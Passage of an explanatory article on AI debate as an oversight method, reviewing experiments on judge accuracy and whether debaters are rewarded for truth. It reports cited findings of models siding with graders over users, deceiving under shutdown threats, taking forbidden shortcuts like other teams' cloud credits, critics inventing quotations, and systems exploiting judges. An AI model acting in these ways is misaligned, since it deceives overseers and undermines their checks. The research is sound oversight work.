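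Debaters could likewise keep habits from earlier training that the debate reward doesn't favour. A debater might stay honest, at least for a while, even when trained with a judge who rewards some lies, but it might also keep flattering people when the judge ignores flattery.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests more directly whether models pursue reward. The researchers trained models on artificial documents that changed their beliefs about what a grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. Versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, often sided with the grader, and did so increasingly as training went on. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's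 preferences by an average of 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

This suggests that a reward drawn in a diagram predicts a model's behaviour better as the model receives more training on rewards. Researchers could test a debater with the same method, by giving it documents which report that judges favour, say, confident statements over accurate ones, and measuring whether it starts to make confident statements at the expense of accuracy.

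Models that have only been told about an incentive behave less predictably. In *Lying to Win* (2026), language models played a game under different instructions. None deceived in the basic version. When the instructions defined what counted as losing, the highest rate of deception was 1.28%. When the instructions included a threat of shutdown, the rate rose to 26.72% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for Qwen-3-235B, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o. An influence diagram could represent losing and shutdown as two bad outcomes on the same path, and one could not predict such different responses from the graph.

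Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models realistic office tasks in which a shortcut was usually useful but forbidden, such as taking cloud credits from another team without approval. The models took the shortcut in only 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models produced about two thirds of those cases. Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, whereas stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The models therefore took the shortcut more often when they needed it, as an incentive analysis would predict. But even with the permitted route blocked, they didn't take it in most runs, whereas an agent that cared only about finishing the task would have.

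Models may also fail to use abilities that would help them reach a goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measured this separately from ability and found that most of the models it tested were not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that irrelevant goal-like cues could influence an agent's behaviour. A debater might therefore miss a winning falsehood it could have found, or pursue something in the transcript that is irrelevant to the verdict.

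When a debater states a falsehood, researchers still have to work out whether the prospect of winning caused it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and then denies it, although nothing in the program favours deception. Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that don't. Researchers could ask a debater the same questions before a judge who would believe a certain falsehood and before one who would reject it. If the debater states the falsehood equally often to both, it is probably just mistaken. If it does so more often to the judge who would believe it, the prospect of winning is probably part of the cause, though the goal of winning may have come from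 the debater's instructions rather than its training.

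## What do experiments show about whether judges reward the truth?

In most experiments with evenly matched debaters, the judge sided with the true answer more than half the time, as required for honesty to be the better strategy in the two-answer game. With human judges, the truth advantage, $p$, ranged from about 58% to 88% and was highest when the judges could check quotations. But in nearly all of these experiments, researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend and averaged the results over many questions. An average doesn't show how the judge leans on each question, and a debater that chooses its own answer can respond to that lean.

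Published papers also report several quantities. Judge accuracy is how often the judge picks the right answer. A debater's win rate is how often the judge picks the answer that the debater defended, right or wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) average a debater's win rate over both sides of each question, so that neither debater benefits from getting the easier side. They measure judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model. The judge is then accurate exactly when the copy defending the truth wins, so judge accuracy estimates $p$. If a strong debater beats a weak one while defending a falsehood, the result may reflect the debaters' skill more than the judge's.

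A high $p$ gives debaters a reason to be honest, but only a training experiment can show whether they learn to give more correct answers.

### Questions about hidden evidence

The first experiment used images instead of language. Irving and colleagues showed two debaters a handwritten digit and hid it from the judge, an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The honest debater had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted the pixels better. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time after six pixels and 85.2% after four. When given random pixels instead, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

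The debaters were search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge during the search. This brought the experiment closer to perfect play than most later ones. The test was also unusually hard for the honest debater, because the researchers counted an image as a win for the liar if the liar won with any of the nine possible lies.

The honest debater's win rate depended heavily on the rules. It fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance.

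Later experiments replaced the hidden image with a hidden story. The debaters could read and quote the story, while the judge had to answer a question about it without seeing it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between people and 74% after hearing a lone human adviser. When AI systems replaced the human experts, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for a lone adviser, not a significant difference. The AI debaters quoted the story less than half as densely as people did and often repeated quotes they had already used. They were also much worse than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, so a lone AI adviser was less likely to mislead the judge.

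Khan and colleagues' debaters did better on the same kind of task. For each question, one copy of a model defended the right answer and another defended the most tempting wrong one, over three rounds with up to 150 words per argument. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the story. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a model write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model rated most convincing. Language-model judges then chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any help.

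Khan and colleagues also rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use to turn results into a measure of skill. If a model has the rating $E_C$ when it defends correct answers and $E_I$ when it defends incorrect ones, then in a debate between two copies

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_C - E_I)/400}}.$$

A $p$ of 0.76 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 200 points. The gap was wider for models that were more persuasive overall, so on this task, better debaters gained more from arguing for the correct answer.

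This is good evidence for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but it depends on the verified quotes. As Khan and colleagues point out, without them a debater could make up a story in which its answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. In the influence diagram, the quotes add a path from the truth to the verdict that doesn't rely on the debaters' word. The models had also been trained in ways that tend to make them honest, so they may have been worse at defending falsehoods than a system that had learned to deceive.

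### Questions with nothing hidden

Most hard questions don't come with a hidden text that settles them. In 2024, some of the researchers who later ran the DeepMind debate-training experiment had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding and logic, without hiding anything from the judge. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over a lone adviser was smaller on these tasks than on the story questions. In one version, a debater chose which answer to defend and its opponent had to take the other side.

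Elasky and colleagues let the opponent agree with the proposed answer. A strong model answered one of 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles, a critic said whether the answer was right, and a weaker judge decided whether to accept it. The judges' score gave equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Compared with a lone adviser, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as they did with a lone adviser.

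In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges mostly summarised the critic's objection and checked it much less often. A judge can therefore have all the evidence it needs and not use it. The influence diagram then has an arrow from the truth to the verdict, but the truth has little effect on the verdict. The critic was free to agree, so these scores measure judge accuracy rather than $p$, which concerns only disagreements.

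Two experiments with human judges come closer to measuring $p$ without hidden evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% among those who heard a single adviser instead.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended assigned sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, and each person judged a single debate. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.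 With a lone adviser instead, accuracy ended almost where it started, at 48.8%.

That rise is statistically significant, but the debaters' incentive depends on whether the true $p$ is above 0.5. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. With a sample of that size, the 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true $p$ could be slightly below 0.5. Even if it isn't, the reward for honesty would be small.

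Combining several judges gave better results. When the researchers grouped their human judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Simple arithmetic predicts something similar. If three judges make independent mistakes and each sides with the truth with probability $p$, their majority does so with probability

$$p^2(3 - 2p),$$

which turns 57.6% into 61.3%. But the same formula turns 40% into 35%. Voting makes a judge's tendency stronger whichever way it points, so on questions where most people fall for the falsehood, a jury gives debaters a bigger reward for lying.

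### Model judges and the difference between a gain and a level

The title of Carro and colleagues' paper says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate, and their results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, though that drop was not statistically significant. It also fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google.

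A debater gains by telling the truth if the judge sides with the truth more than half the time after the debate, however accurate the judge was beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after hearing the debates but still rewarded the truth 79% of the time, far more often than the human judges who improved. Of the three models, only Gemma gave debaters no clear reason to be honest.

However, the larger models did well mainly because they already knew most of the answers. People want to use debate on questions the judge doesn't know the answer to, so the improvement in accuracy may be a better guide to how judges would do on those questions than the level of accuracy.

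Carro and colleagues also instructed model judges to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 93.4% of the time with the true belief and 8.1% with the false one, so debaters facing the misinformed version would win far more often by defending the falsehood. The average of 50.8% obscures this, because it makes the judge appear to reward honesty and lying about equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcame the false belief more often, but was still right only 20.2% of the time. These judges were following an instruction, so the figures probably exaggerate how firmly a model would hold a mistaken belief of its own.

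These are the main results from debates with opposing sides. The figures for lone advisers show how often the judge was right, counting both advisers who argued for correct answers and those who argued for incorrect ones.

| Experiment | Task | Judge | Correct side won the debate | Accuracy with a lone adviser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irving and colleagues | Hidden digit, six pixels | Image classifier | 88.9% | Not tested |
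| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Hidden story, human debaters | People | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Hidden story, AI debaters | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, verified quotes | People | 88% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, verified quotes | Language model | 76% | 54% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | COVID-19 claims | People | 70.1% | 60.0% |
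| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science | People | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science | Claude Sonnet 4 | 78.9% | 76.6% |

### Why persuasion without an opponent doesn't measure p

A judge can score badly in the last column just by being trusting, so the column is not a good measure of how well judges resist lies. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about experiments on training debaters, reports that the AI judge in an earlier study believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time. If the adviser is right half the time, a judge that believes it 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, has an accuracy of 50%. That score doesn't show which side would win if the judge heard both.

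A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a judge starts undecided and accepts an answer with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Suppose also that a good case for a true answer multiplies the judge's odds on that answer by 9, and a good case for a false answer multiplies them by 6. A lone adviser then succeeds 90% of the time when it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong, so the judge is accurate 52% of the time. In a debate, the two cases largely cancel out, leaving odds of 9 to 6 on the truth, so $p$ is 0.6.

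If we swap the numbers so that the false case is stronger, the lone adviser is as persuasive as before, and judge accuracy falls only from 52% to 48%. But $p$ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so debaters now have an incentive to lie.

The same reasoning applies to studies of how well AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance and could earn bonuses of £1,000. The advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to writing at human speed and length.

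These results show that a debater could influence a human judge a lot, but they compare AI systems with people, not true claims with false ones. In a debate between two AI systems, both sides can produce information at the same speed, so this advantage would cancel out unless facts are easier to find for the true side, which is what $p$ measures.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) describes a test in which one model makes a forceful, emotional case for a false claim and another explains the true answer without persuasive techniques. If a model judge picks the falsehood, it has a weakness that debaters could exploit. But an honest debater that wanted to win would also argue forcefully, and the test doesn't show whether the falsehood would still win against such an opponent.

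Lone-adviser experiments are more informative about training without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen and others, as showing that training on human approval can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that a system in training can also easily learn to exploit untrained model judges, even on school-level mathematics. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, making lone advisers more persuasive lowered judge accuracy, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. Making debaters more persuasive raised it. The most natural explanation is that an opponent can expose a bad argument, although part of the difference may arise because the judge trusts lone advisers too much.

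### What happens when debaters train to win?

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by picking the best of several drafts, without changing the model itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes training debaters on the hidden-story task, where they had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The researchers also trained the judge to be better calibrated, so that it wouldn't simply believe whoever spoke. Judge accuracy rose as the debaters got better at winning, and debate was the only method for which stronger training had a significant positive effect.

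The experiment also included pairs of advisers that each made a case without replying to the other. Comparing these pairs with real debates shows how much refutation adds beyond letting the judge compare two cases. A later result suggests that comparison alone does little to protect the judge from exploitation. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions to the same mathematics problem and rewarded the one it preferred, the system learned to exploit the judge even faster than a lone adviser did.

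Kenton and colleagues' main experiment is more relevant here than assigned debates, because the solver picked its own answer. Assigned debates don't show what a debater would say if it could choose, even when training on them raises judge accuracy. In the main experiment, training with a critic led to more right answers than training a lone adviser, and the judge stayed reliable for longer. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic began bluffing by inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge, but the solver's replies also became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations.

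A judge's verdicts can also get worse while the solver's answers get better. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which the solver gave more and more right answers while its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Suppose, for example, that harsh criticism leads a judge to accept only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 90% of solutions are right, the judge's verdict is correct just 36% of the time. But a right solution is still three times as likely to win as a wrong one, so training continues to favour right solutions even though most verdicts are wrong.

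Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 with a substitute for training that takes little compute. For each of 28 questions in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each. The group calculated which solutions would survive if the solver, the critic or both selected whatever worked best on the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions to please the judge raised the solver's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most effective criticisms made no detectable difference.

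Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite from some preliminary runs, in which critics that didn't train alongside the solver were no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing the best of 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a critic than a full training run, in which the solver can learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment suggest that training the critic might start to help at that point. With only 28 questions, they could also have missed a modest effect.

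Guan and Hou (2026) report a more pessimistic result in *When Debate Fails*. They trained small models, with one to eight billion parameters, on prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60%, and the prover's rewards stayed close to zero or below it. Guan and Hou see this as evidence that a system won't necessarily learn to follow incentives that are good in theory.

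That is a fair warning, but the experiment can't show whether lying wins, because the prover hadn't learned to play the game. Its behaviour barely changed from its starting point, and in a sample transcript its sub-claims had little to do with the original claim.

### From an average to an answer

Khan and colleagues' model judge sided with the truth in 76% of debates in which the debaters were assigned their answers. If two debaters facing such a judge could each choose which answer to defend, and knew which one the judge leaned toward on every question, how often would they tell the truth?

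If $p$ is 0.76 on each question, they would always tell the truth. But the same average could come from a judge who always sides with the truth on 52% of the questions and is evenly split on the other 48%. The debaters would then have a reason to be honest on only 52% of questions. That is the worst case, because if $\bar p$ is the average, the share of questions on which honesty pays must be at least

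$$2\bar p - 1.$$

The human judges in the same experiment averaged 88%, which gives a minimum of 76%. For the human judges in Carro and colleagues' study, the minimum is only 15%, even if we ignore the margin of error. The true shares are probably well above these minimums, but we can't tell how far above from the published averages.

How much this matters depends on how well the debaters can predict the judge. If they can't predict how its verdicts vary between questions, they would respond to how it decides on average and be honest on every question. Debaters that know exactly which falsehoods the judge finds plausible would be honest only where honesty helps them win. The same judge could therefore get less honest answers from more capable debaters.

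The judge in the digit experiment had predictable weaknesses. Irving and colleagues found that successful lies were concentrated on two digits, and that the judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. A debater that could choose its answer would have reason to call many 4s a 9. The liar could use whichever of the nine lies worked, so the 88.9% is a better guide to what free debaters would say than an average over typical lies. But in the story experiments, the false answer came from the question set, and a free debater might think of a more persuasive one.

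Assigning sides also changes which disagreements the judge sees. Half of the debaters have to defend an answer they might never have chosen, and some of those answers are hopeless. Debaters who chose their own answers would drop the hopeless ones and disagree only where each side thought it had a chance. The judge would probably do worse on those questions than on the full set, so $p$ measured in assigned debates may be too high for the disagreements that would occur when debaters choose.

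A better test is to let a system choose its answers while it trains and then count how many are right. Kenton and colleagues did this for the solver, whose accuracy at its best came within three percentage points of that of the system they trained with the answer key. Most of its mistakes therefore probably came from the difficulty of the problems rather than from an incentive to deceive. But their critic had to argue that the solution was wrong even when it was right. The game that Irving and colleagues proposed would not require this.
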